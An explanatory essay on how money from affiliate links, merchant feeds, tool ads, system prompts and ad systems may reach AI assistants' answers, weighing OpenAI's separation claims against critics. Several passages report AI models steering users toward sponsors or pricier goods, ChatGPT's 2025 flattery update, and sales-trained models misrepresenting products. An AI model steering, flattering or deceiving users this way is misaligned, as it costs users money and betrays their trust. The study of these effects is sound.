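# Whether commercial tool and retrieval integrations carry hidden incentives into AI assistants' answers

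## How money can reach an assistant's answer

An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent that uses a large language model to answer questions or act on a user's behalf. The first assistants relied only on what their models had learned in training. Current assistants also search the web, read product data supplied by shops, and use outside services such as flight searches and payment systems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them use it to research products and decide what to buy.

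Many of the pages, shops and services behind such answers earn money when the user buys something. In some cases the operator, the company that runs the assistant and writes its standing instructions, does too. People disagree about whether this money biases the answers, often because they have different payments in mind. To show where money can come in, this section follows a single request through ChatGPT, because OpenAI has published explanations of most of the steps.

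### From the question to the buy button

Suppose a user types "best headphones under $150". A language model by itself has no access to this week's prices or reviews, so the software around it runs a search and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes. This step is called retrieval, and an answer based on the retrieved text is called a search-grounded answer.

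An assistant usually rewrites the user's question before sending it to a search engine. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more narrower queries and may send more after reading the results. In OpenAI's example, a question about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". ChatGPT can also use saved facts about the user, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones. The headphones question might become one query for recent reviews and another for prices. This step requires no payment, but the rewriting has commercial consequences later.

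Many of the pages an assistant retrieves about headphones will be "best of" lists, whose publishers often rely on affiliate links for income. An affiliate link contains a code that identifies the publisher, so the shop can pay it a commission when a reader follows the link and buys. Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026), an article on the site Pickuma, has two affiliate links near the top, both to investment books on Amazon and both ending in the tag "pickuma-20". The assistant's operator receives nothing from these links and may not know about them. But a publisher has a reason to recommend headphones that earn it a commission over headphones that don't, and an assistant that condenses the list may repeat that preference.

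Some publishers disclose that they earn commissions from links. The technology site Android Authority prints "Affiliate links on Android Authority may earn us a commission" above Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). If an assistant uses a paragraph from the middle of such an article, it may well leave out the notice. According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT shopping tool promises ‘in-depth’ research*, OpenAI trained its ChatGPT shopping tool to avoid sites that are spammy or overly commercial, with pop-up ads as one warning sign. A clean-looking review site funded by commissions would probably still get through.

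Web pages also go out of date, so assistants take merchant feeds, structured files in which a shop lists its products with prices, stock and descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), shops share feeds and promotions with ChatGPT, some through companies such as Salesforce and Stripe. Shopify passes on its merchants' product data without any action from them.

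The model may also call a tool, an outside service that it reaches through a programming interface (API). The tool's provider writes a description of what the tool does and which inputs it takes. The model reads the descriptions of the available tools and writes a short structured request, say for headphones with a maximum price of 150. The assistant's software sends the request and adds the reply to the model's context, next to the web pages. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for this exchange.

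A tool provider can sell advertisers space in the tool's reply, or add its own affiliate codes to the links. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such ads on 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers, or 0.57%. The count excludes servers that require a login. On about half of the 226 servers that returned ads to test queries, the provider had inserted the ads itself. Most of these ads were affiliate links, possibly on results the tool would have returned anyway.

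The same study shows why rewriting the question matters. When the researchers repeated a query, the two sets of ads were almost identical, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept the topic but changed the intent, for most tools by turning the query into "buy … online", the overlap fell by 0.40. So searches for "headphones" and "buy headphones online" can make money for different companies, and the assistant, rather than the user, may have chosen the wording.

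Sellers pay for high positions in the list of options that the model receives. A headphone maker might pay a marketplace, or the provider of a shopping tool, to put its product first, with or without a "sponsored" mark. ChatGPT instead orders merchants by availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant makes the product or is its main seller, according to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. Position is still valuable there, because the price in ChatGPT's first response typically comes from the first merchant on the list, which may not be the cheapest.

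*Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) describes an AI system as taking a question, drawing on pieces of information, and producing an answer. The information includes search results, tool replies, and what the model already knew. An ordinary banner ad appears beside the answer and doesn't change it. What the paper calls a generative advertisement becomes part of the information the system draws on, so it can change the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for the best running shoes under $100, and a new shoe company has paid to be discussed among the established brands.

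The system prompt is one of two more channels at this step. It contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, placed in the context before the user's question, and the user normally does not see it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a flight-booking assistant using system prompts they had written to favour certain airlines. One reads, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". In some trials they added a sentence telling the model that the booking company would earn 1, 10 or 20% of the ticket price. Here the airline pays the operator, and the operator states its interest to the model in plain English.

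The other channel is the seller's own wording. Sellers write the product descriptions in a feed, which enter the assistant's context with everything else. A seller may add a cue such as "best-seller", or rework whole pages so that assistants cite them, a practice that marketers call generative engine optimization (GEO). The seller may pay a consultant for this work, but does not pay anyone for the recommendation itself. OpenAI now lets verified businesses revise the catalogues, prices and availability in their own ChatGPT listings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). ChatGPT also generates labels, such as "Budget-friendly", from data that may come from third parties. OpenAI warns that this label might only mean that reviewers often mention good value.

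The interface adds ads and buttons around the finished text. Advertisers pay the operator per thousand views or per click, much as they do elsewhere on the web. In ChatGPT, the ads come after the answer. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a grocery delivery ad after recipe ideas. According to the market survey in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026), Google's ads can also appear above its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search page, and in some markets within them.

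When an assistant offers a button to book or buy, the seller may pay a fee on the sale to a marketplace, a booking site or the assistant's operator. Owen, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI initially takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, though CNBC expects that these purchases could become a source of revenue. An operator that earned a share of each sale would have some reason to favor answers that lead to a purchase.

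### Payment, effect, disclosure, harm

People who argue about these channels tend to conflate four questions: whether a payment took place, whether it changed the answer, whether the assistant disclosed it in the answer, and whether the user ended up worse off.

In principle, payment leaves a record, such as a contract or a code in a link, though outsiders cannot always see it.

Whether the payment changed anything is much harder to establish, because it takes a comparison with an answer that nobody saw. Qiu and Mei put this as a formula. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the context of the request. The effect of a commercial intervention π is then

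P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

or, in words, the probability that the assistant recommends or selects the product with the intervention in place, minus the probability without it. If one pair of headphones came up in 30 of 100 answers with a paid listing and in 18 of 100 without, the effect would be 12 percentage points. For a paid listing the comparison is easy to picture: take the listing out and run the request again. It is less clear what "without" means for a review that exists only because of affiliate commissions. It could mean the same review minus its links, or a different review, or no page at all.

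*TourMart* (2026), an audit tool for travel assistants, has a simulated traveller, itself a language model, evaluate the same travel bundles twice, once with a message from an assistant told that it sells for margin and once with a bare factual description. With the model Qwen as the traveller, the assistant's message produced 7.69 percentage points of steering. Because the factual description contains no sales language, some of that gap may come from ordinary salesmanship and would remain if every bundle paid the same commission.

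A disclosure may not reach the person using the assistant. A publisher's notice reaches the publisher's readers, while a "sponsored" label in a tool's reply goes to the model, which may repeat it or drop it. Many tools supply no label at all. Pouryousef and colleagues found an explicit sponsored label on only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they examined. The person asking about headphones needs to see, in the answer or on the screen around it, that somebody paid.

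Payment can influence an assistant's answer without harming the user. Qiu and Mei point out that people with little time and too much information may gain from a system that shows them relevant products, and a paid listing could well lead the user to a better pair of headphones at a lower price. The user is harmed when payment leads the assistant to recommend something more expensive or less suitable than it otherwise would have.

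A hidden incentive here is a payment that could change an answer and that the answer does not disclose. The payment may go to anyone involved in producing the answer, including a publisher or tool provider the user has never heard of. The definition does not require harm, or proof that the payment changed the answer, because that proof is usually lacking. It excludes a clearly labelled ad under the answer, and a model's tendency to favor famous brands if nobody paid for it.

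That last exclusion matters because users can lose money without any hidden incentive. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to spend on an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary online search, and the others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items. People with a chatbot spent more than people with search, and the goods they bought had no better ratings. The spending gap was widest with the customized version, at more than one euro on average, but the ordinary chatbots raised spending too. The ordinary chatbots had no sponsor in the experiment, so a rule requiring assistants to disclose every payment would not have helped their users, who were worse off if Amazon ratings are a fair guide to quality.

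### Where the disagreement lies

Operators say they keep payment from influencing answers. According to them, the model selects products because they fit the request, ads are labeled and appear separately, and advertisers cannot buy a place in the text.

Critics reply that money can influence an answer without anyone buying it. Commissions influence which reviews get written, sellers write their own listings, and tool providers add paid links before the model starts its answer. An operator could keep every promise about advertising and still deliver answers shaped by other people's money.

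Another view is that both sides overstate the role of payment. Models have their own biases, such as toward well-known brands or a certain position in a list, and these may influence more choices than any sponsor does. If so, an assistant with no commercial ties would still give biased advice about headphones.

The three views part ways on six questions:

1. Do commercially interested sources change search-grounded answers, or would the model have named the same products anyway?
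2. Do shopping agents, the assistants that compare products and choose or buy one for the user, favour sellers who pay for position or write for the agent?
3. Do the descriptions that providers write for their own tools decide which service an assistant calls?
4. Does a model side with a sponsor when its operator asks it to?
5. Do people notice paid steering, and does a label protect them?
6. Can outsiders detect the influence when they have no access to the operator's contracts or system prompt?

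## The operators' case that answers are kept apart from payment

OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, and for about six months it also took a fee when users bought products there. It says neither kind of payment affects which products ChatGPT recommends. The company has made this promise several times since 2025, but the wording varies between pages, and some versions cover less than others.

### What OpenAI promises

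The best-known promise concerns ads. In January 2026, a few weeks before the first ads appeared, OpenAI published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under "answer independence", OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it optimizes for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always separate from the answer and clearly labeled. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, put user trust ahead of revenue, and always offer a way to use ChatGPT without ads.

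OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. According to the page, the model can't see the ad below its answer by default.

OpenAI makes a separate promise about product results, the cards with pictures and prices that ChatGPT shows when someone asks what to buy. When the company began charging sellers a fee on some purchases in September 2025, it said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) that these results were "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user" and that the fee did not influence them.

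Google has put ads in some of its AI products but not others. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) covers a count of ads inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search. For the Gemini app, a closer counterpart to ChatGPT, Google insisted in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads, according to Fortune (2026). That statement left open how Gemini would treat advertisers if the plans changed. An ad inside an AI Overview also doesn't prove that payment altered the summary around it, since the two can come from different systems.

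The AI search company Perplexity gave up its advertising programme in February 2026, according to the website *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?* (2026). The site is anonymous and therefore a weak source.

### Why the separation might hold

OpenAI's first argument is commercial. People use ChatGPT for important and personal tasks, and the company says they need to trust that its answers are never driven by advertising. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. By December 2026, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year. If OpenAI sold influence over answers to increase its ad revenue, it would risk losing users' trust and, with it, the larger revenue from the rest of its business.

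This argument has some merit, but it depends on users finding out. Someone who buys slightly worse headphones on ChatGPT's advice will rarely learn that a better pair existed. OpenAI reported in a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. Those results are consistent with ads having no influence on answers, but also with a small influence that nobody noticed.

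The second argument is that ads pay for access. Running ChatGPT is expensive, and most users don't subscribe. Ads appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on Plus or the more expensive plans. Free users can also switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. This explains why OpenAI wants advertising revenue. It is less relevant to the answers, except that ads give the company a way to earn money from free users without changing the answers.

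The engineering argument is the strongest of the three. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning) and looks for ads with similar embeddings. Separately, a language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and proposes candidate ads. ChatGPT's reply still arrives on time if the ad service is slow or fails, which suggests that the reply does not wait for anything from the ad system.

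When several ads qualify, relevance and price decide between them. OpenAI tells advertisers that it runs a relevance-weighted second-price auction. Auctions of this kind typically multiply each bid by a relevance score. If one headphone maker bids $4 per click with a score of 0.5 and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8, the weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.4. The lower bidder wins and pays $2.50 per click, the amount it needed to match its rival. In this design, a bigger budget improves an advertiser's chance of appearing under the answer but does not affect the answer itself.

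Information therefore flows only from the conversation to the ad. If the model never reads the ad, removing it should not change the probability of any recommendation. This protects answers more reliably than telling a model to ignore its sponsors. In the flight-booking experiment described earlier, the sponsor's interest was in the system prompt, which the model read before every answer.

OpenAI allows one exception: a user can press "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad to share it with the model and ask questions about it. The company says advertisers do not influence those responses either. But the model has just read the advertiser's own headline and description, so the promise can only mean that the advertiser has no other influence.

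The account of the ad system comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. But the account is specific, and a false one would be risky for a company with tens of thousands of advertisers and many engineers who know how the system works.

### From shopping results to a $3 billion ad business

OpenAI began adding shopping features to ChatGPT in April 2025, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. Users could browse recommended products and compare prices, then follow a link to the shop to buy.

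On September 29, 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, a "Buy" button inside the chat. It started with Etsy sellers in the United States, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. The seller paid a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI did not disclose the amount and refunded the fee if the buyer returned the product, according to Search Engine Land's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT brings agentic commerce to life*.

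Instant Checkout lasted about six months. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the first version had not been flexible enough, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products. Fortune (2026), in a June article on OpenAI's work with Visa, attributed the feature's end to its errors and to the fee, which had deterred most merchants. It may not have disappeared at once, since TechInformed noted after the March announcement that OpenAI's documentation still offered it to approved partners.

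By then OpenAI also had income from ads, which it began testing on February 9, 2026, with logged-in adults in the United States. It kept the ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. In May it opened a self-service system for advertisers and let them bid per click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). In September it made a deal with Amazon that opened ChatGPT to Amazon's advertisers, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026).

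ChatGPT's ad revenue grew quickly. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* puts the annualized pace at $100 million in March. It had reached $1 billion by August 31, when OpenAI published *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put it at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. These figures extrapolate a short period of sales to a full year, and the latest followed Cyber Monday, so it may well fall in January.

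The advertising also spread to more countries. In April, only advertisers in the United States could buy ChatGPT ads. By September 24, OpenAI listed 63 countries, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). A month later, EconoTimes reported that the programme reached 89 countries.

Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports results from the search-marketing firm SE Ranking that the article calls preliminary. The firm tried 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25 to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. About 14% of the ads were a poor match for the conversation, which SE Ranking attributes to advertisers describing in ordinary language the conversations where they want to appear, instead of bidding on keywords. The survey measured how common ads have become,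 but we can't tell from a count of ads whether the answers above them changed.

In November 2026 OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents complete purchases once the user approves. OpenAI initially takes no cut of these purchases. If that changes, an old question about Instant Checkout will apply again.

### Ranking products and ranking merchants

OpenAI's announcement of Instant Checkout said that Instant Checkout items were "not preferred in product results". The next statement said that, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each one had Instant Checkout enabled. These statements can seem to conflict, but the first is about products and the second is about merchants selling the same product. OpenAI is therefore correct when it points to the first, and trade reports are correct when they mention the second. The distinction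 was easy to miss, and Kahn (2025) added a clarification about it to *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* the day after publication.

The two statements apply to different steps. When a user asks for headphones under $150, ChatGPT first decides which headphones to show. According to OpenAI, a pair that the user could buy through Instant Checkout had no advantage at this step over one that required a visit to a shop's website. If the user then selects a pair that five shops stock, ChatGPT ranks the shops. Instant Checkout did count in this ranking, alongside price, availability and the other factors that ChatGPT still uses.

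Shops with Instant Checkout had agreed to pay OpenAI a fee. If two shops were otherwise equal, the one that paid could come first. OpenAI said it used these factors "to optimize the user experience", which is plausible, since buying without leaving the chat saves time. But Instant Checkout also earned OpenAI money, and an outsider who saw these shops rise in the list could not have told whether the user's convenience or OpenAI's income was responsible. OpenAI also did not say how much weight Instant Checkout had in the ranking.

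The stakes at the second step are lower, because the user gets the same headphones from any honest shop, though the price, delivery and returns policy can differ. Price matters most, since the user normally sees the first merchant's price first. Suppose a shop with Instant Checkout charged $149 and one without it charged $139. If the first shop ranked higher, the headphones would look $10 more expensive than necessary, and the user might overpay or choose a different pair. A preference among merchants could therefore affect which product people bought, even if ChatGPT had ranked the products fairly. However, price also counted in the merchant ranking, and OpenAI now says that ChatGPT tries to highlight the lowest price it knows of and may mark it "Best price".

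OpenAI no longer lists Instant Checkout among its published factors for ranking merchants. The list begins with "factors like", so it may not be complete, and OpenAI expects the ranking to change. The list does not mention ChatGPT Wallet.

### What the promises leave out

OpenAI's promise of answer independence covers ads in ChatGPT, but not commissions that shops pay to review sites, even if ChatGPT draws on those sites' reviews. OpenAI says ChatGPT chooses products based on data from sellers and other providers, "other third-party content", and what the model generated before it received any new search results. ChatGPT also summarizes reviews from public websites, which OpenAI does not verify.

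The promise also does not cover text that sellers write themselves, which OpenAI encourages them to supply. TechInformed reports that, according to OpenAI's materials for merchants, filling in the required and recommended fields of a product feed improves ranking and relevance. In November 2026 the company launched a service for businesses, announced in *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. The service's sales page, *Businesses in ChatGPT*, invites owners to "understand and shape how you show up" and notes that ChatGPT may use the information they provide to answer customers. Eligible businesses can also set up a Business Agent, which talks to customers under guidelines the business controls. None of this means that a seller can buy a higher ranking, and a complete and accurate feed also helps the user. But a seller with the staff to write a good feed may gain an advantage that has little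 to do with the quality of its products.

The promises can also change. In February 2026 OpenAI said that when several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. Three months later it introduced bidding per click, and its help page now lists bids alongside relevance. The change affected only the order of the ads, so it didn't break the promise about answers. The January principles guarantee one ad-free paid plan, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that this leaves room for ads on the others. Search Engine Land's article, by a marketing agency executive, predicted in 2025 that paid placement in the shopping results was "only a matter of time". As of December 2026 OpenAI still says product results are not ads.

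OpenAI has, however, removed a broader assurance from its shopping help page. At the end of October 2026, the page said that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that they were not ads, "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". By December 5, it said only that product results are not ads, and referred readers to its description of how ChatGPT selects them. The business service and ChatGPT Wallet both launched between those dates.

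The edit may mean very little, since the description of how ChatGPT ranks merchants is the same in both versions and companies often trim their help pages. But it removed the assurance that partnerships don't influence product results. A partnership can influence a result without turning it into an ad, for example if a shop ranks higher because it supports a partner's checkout.

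## The critics' case that incentives enter without anyone buying an answer

Critics of advertising in AI assistants can accept OpenAI's account of its ad system and still expect money to bias the answers. They point to the history of web search, the law on trustees and agents, the pages assistants read, and the measurements operators use in training.

### What happened to search

The best-known warning came from Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, while they were at Stanford. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), the paper describing their prototype, they predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. Brin and Page argued that a company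 that sold phone ads would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers.

Brin and Page feared several forms of bias. A company called OpenText reportedly sold the top positions for particular queries, which caused an uproar. A search company could also add a small bonus to the scores of "friendly" firms, which hardly anyone would notice, or it could leave its results poor. Brin and Page found that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage in a search for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that query, which a better search engine would have made unnecessary. They did not show that the omission was deliberate.

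Google later became an advertising company, and ads became harder to tell apart from results across the industry. In June 2013, Engle (2013), an associate director at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to search companies to update guidance from 2002. The FTC said paid results had become less recognizable as advertising in recent years. In the letter, as quoted by eWeek, Engle counted any payment for including or ranking a result as advertising.

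The separation inside Google also came under strain. In February 2019 its advertising managers declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was behind forecast. In their email, a trial exhibit (Fisher and Dischler, *Search revenue code yellow*, 2019), they wrote that Google prides itself on "not asking our teams to worry about revenue", then asked the Search and Chrome teams to each name someone to investigate why people were searching less than expected. The emergency would end once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and new revenue features were on schedule. It lasted seven weeks, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote to other executives that his team was "getting too close to the money".

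Google replies that neither its ad systems nor the ads on a page affect the organic results, and the emails don't contradict this. They show managers under pressure, but no advertiser paying for a better ranking. The precedent is therefore good evidence that ad labels become less noticeable over time and that revenue targets reach the people who build the product, but weaker evidence that the rankings became biased.

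Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its ads, expects a similar decline there. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she thinks the first ads will probably follow OpenAI's principles, but she worries about later versions because the company is building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She compares OpenAI to Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* cites the writer Cory Doctorow's theory of "enshittification", in which platforms attract users first and then turn to serving business customers.

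Before OpenAI launched ads, its employees discussed having models favor sponsored content in their answers, according to a report in The Information summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses*. OpenAI can point out that it turned this option down and put ads below the answer instead, but critics can respond that the idea might return.

### A conflict of interest without proof of harm

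A fiduciary, such as a trustee, makes decisions on another person's behalf and must put that person's interests first. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues that companies offering AI assistants can owe their users the same duty, because they design an assistant to come across as acting for the user and invite the user to rely on it. Lange thinks months of use, with custom instructions and accumulated personal details, would create this duty, though a single question about headphones might not.

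A trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture she personally profits from breaches her duty of loyalty even if the venture succeeds, because she had a conflict of interest when she decided. By the same reasoning, an operator that controls how the assistant responds and has a financial interest in keeping people engaged has a conflict whether or not any user is worse off. Lange says the operator must eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralize it, for example by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that train the model. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

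Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, want the law to impose fiduciary duties on AI agents. An agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's needs, even if another airline paid a larger kickback. They expect companies to object that AI is too complex to guarantee its loyalty, and they reply that this would be a reason not to deploy it. They also cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. That figure doesn't show that Sparky caused the extra spending, since people planning a big shop may be more likely to use it.

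OpenAI can reasonably reply, in Lange's own terms, that keeping the ad system away from the model is a way to neutralize the conflict. Lange doubts that separation is enough when companies also train their models to increase engagement.

Others question the duty itself. Lange acknowledges the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel's view that fiduciary duties are only default contract terms. If so, people who knowingly accept a free service with ads may have agreed to less than full loyalty. Khan and Pozen, criticizing earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries, argued that the conflict of interest is built into the business, and that the duty would be hard to enforce at scale and could crowd out stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to extended relationships with assistants and proposing it alongside regulation. Even if he is right, his argument concerns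 what operators owe their users and doesn't show whether any answer has changed.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, says it avoids the conflict by not running ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Even ads kept separate from the answer would reward the company for time spent in the chat, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic adds that advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it.

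Anthropic competes with OpenAI and gains if people come to distrust ChatGPT. It bought Super Bowl advertising with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Its revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts, which also depend on people coming back. Its advertising policy rules out sponsored links, advertiser influence and unrequested product placements. The policy does not mention fees on purchases, though Anthropic plans to let Claude handle purchases from start to finish. The company says it will explain its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy.

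### How an ad-free assistant inherits commissions

Anthropic says that when someone asks Claude to research running shoes, Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. Even if that is true, Claude may repeat the preferences of review sites that earn affiliate commissions.

Suppose an assistant retrieves ten headphone reviews, each from a different publisher, and shops pay a publisher 4% of the price when a reader buys through its review. The publisher earns $6 on a $150 pair and $2 on a $50 pair. If six of the ten publishers favour the expensive pair for that reason, an accurate summary of all ten reviews will favour it too, even though nobody has paid the assistant's operator and the model has done what the user asked.

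But people who use an ordinary search engine read the same reviews, so critics need to explain why an assistant would make things worse. Zac and Gal suggest one reason. Shoppers used to get information from separate places, such as search engines, marketplaces and influencers who often marked their endorsements as advertising, and could decide how much to trust each. An assistant combines everything into a single recommendation, which can remove the clues shoppers used to judge each source.

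The best reply is that combining sources can also help. Someone who reads only one review is fully exposed to its publisher's interests, while an assistant that reads ten may average them out. This works if different publishers earn more from different products, but not if they all earn more from expensive ones, as in the example. Zac and Gal found that chatbots directed shoppers towards established brands, while Amazon's search favoured best-sellers. Commissions could partly explain the chatbots' results, but so could the fact that well-known brands appear more often in the text that models learn from.

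### Drift through metrics and training

An operator can also favour revenue without deciding to, if it chooses a measure of success that tends to rise with revenue and then keeps whatever changes improve that measure.

Google's search team once used the number of queries as such a measure. More queries meant more chances to show ads, but Gomes disliked the metric because a better search engine helps people find answers quickly. In a 2019 draft email, he noted that his team could easily increase queries by turning off spell correction. He testified that they would never have done that, and he and the head of advertising agreed to replace the metric.

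Something similar happened with ChatGPT in 2025, although advertising wasn't involved. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an update that April added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. It later withdrew the update.

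El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models are trained to make sales. They had two small models, Llama and Qwen, write pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Another model, playing 20 different customers, chose between pairs of pitches. The researchers trained the writers on the winning pitches using two methods, one of which also taught them to predict the customers' comments. A separate model then checked new pitches against the original product descriptions. Although nobody had told the models to deceive, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama and from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen, under whichever method produced the larger increase for each.

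These increases amount to three to five more misleading pitches per thousand, and larger increases did not consistently come with larger gains in sales. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama's training. Qwen had the larger rise in misrepresentation and almost no gain in sales. The experiment shows that training on buyers' choices can make a model less honest, but not that a model has to become less honest to sell more.

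Advertising could make such drift harder to undo. Wu and Bao point out that companies train models on users' reactions to earlier answers. If some of those answers contained sponsored material and nobody tracked it, the next model could learn to recommend the sponsor's product without any payment. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers should prevent this as long as it holds.

Operators can reply that they test for drift and correct it, as OpenAI did with flattery. Rewarding engagement would also be more likely to produce longer conversations or more suggestions to buy something than a preference for one headphone brand. However, users noticed the flattery because it was obvious, and a slight increase in shopping suggestions would be much easier to miss.

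### Why an operator might accept worse answers

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, use an economic model to work out what plans an operator would offer if it could sell both ads and subscriptions. They assume a single operator with no competitors. For each plan it chooses the quality of the service, q, the amount of advertising, α, from 0 to 1, and the price, T. Users differ in how much they value quality, θ, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user's benefit from a plan is

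θq(1 − δα) − T

where δ is the share of quality lost at the maximum level of advertising. Ji and colleagues give several reasons for this loss: sponsorship may steer recommendations towards less suitable products, and users may trust the answers less or withhold useful details. The operator's advertising revenue from each user is

λqα + r̄(α − α²/2)

The first term means that ads earn more when the service is better, for instance because an assistant that understands a request well can match ads to it. The second is revenue that doesn't depend on quality.

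The operator doesn't know how much each user values quality, so it has to give its best customers a reason not to choose a cheaper plan. Ads make the middle plans less useful, which lets the operator charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it.

In one of the paper's examples, λ is 0.2, δ is 0.6 and r̄ is 0.15. With these values, the quarter of users who value quality least get no useful service, with or without ads. The next 42% are better off than if the operator sold only subscriptions, because ads pay for a service they would not otherwise get or improve the one they have. The top third are worse off, including the 15% who see no ads.

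Limiting ads can be better for users than banning them completely. In a second example, where ads do more damage, users' total benefit is 0.032 without a limit, 0.042 under a ban, and 0.049 when the operator may use up to 78% of the maximum level.

The model supports OpenAI's argument that ads pay for access, but it also implies that an operator has a reason to tolerate worse answers on its cheaper plans, even if no advertiser asks for them. Because the model assumes that ads reduce quality, it can't be evidence that they do. It also assumes a single operator, which matters because a ChatGPT subscriber facing a higher price could switch to Claude.

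### Where the predictions differ

If operators are right, an assistant's recommendations should not depend on what anyone earns from them. Under the inheritance argument, replacing commission-funded reviews with comparable reviews from publishers that earn no commission should change the recommendations, and assistants with and without ads should show a similar bias when they read the same pages.

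Drift should appear over time as more shopping suggestions or longer conversations after an operator starts to depend on advertising. Comparing users with ads on to users with ads off could miss it, because both groups may be using the same trained model. Free and paid plans are also hard to compare, because the paid plan may have a better model. A stronger test would be to ask several assistants, including some without ads, the same questions every month.

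If AI assistants follow the precedent of search, ads will become harder to tell apart from answers. The effect on an advertiser's own products is less clear. They would appear more often if the operator favoured its customers, but less often if it behaved like the search engine that left out the airline's homepage. An average across all advertisers could hide both effects.

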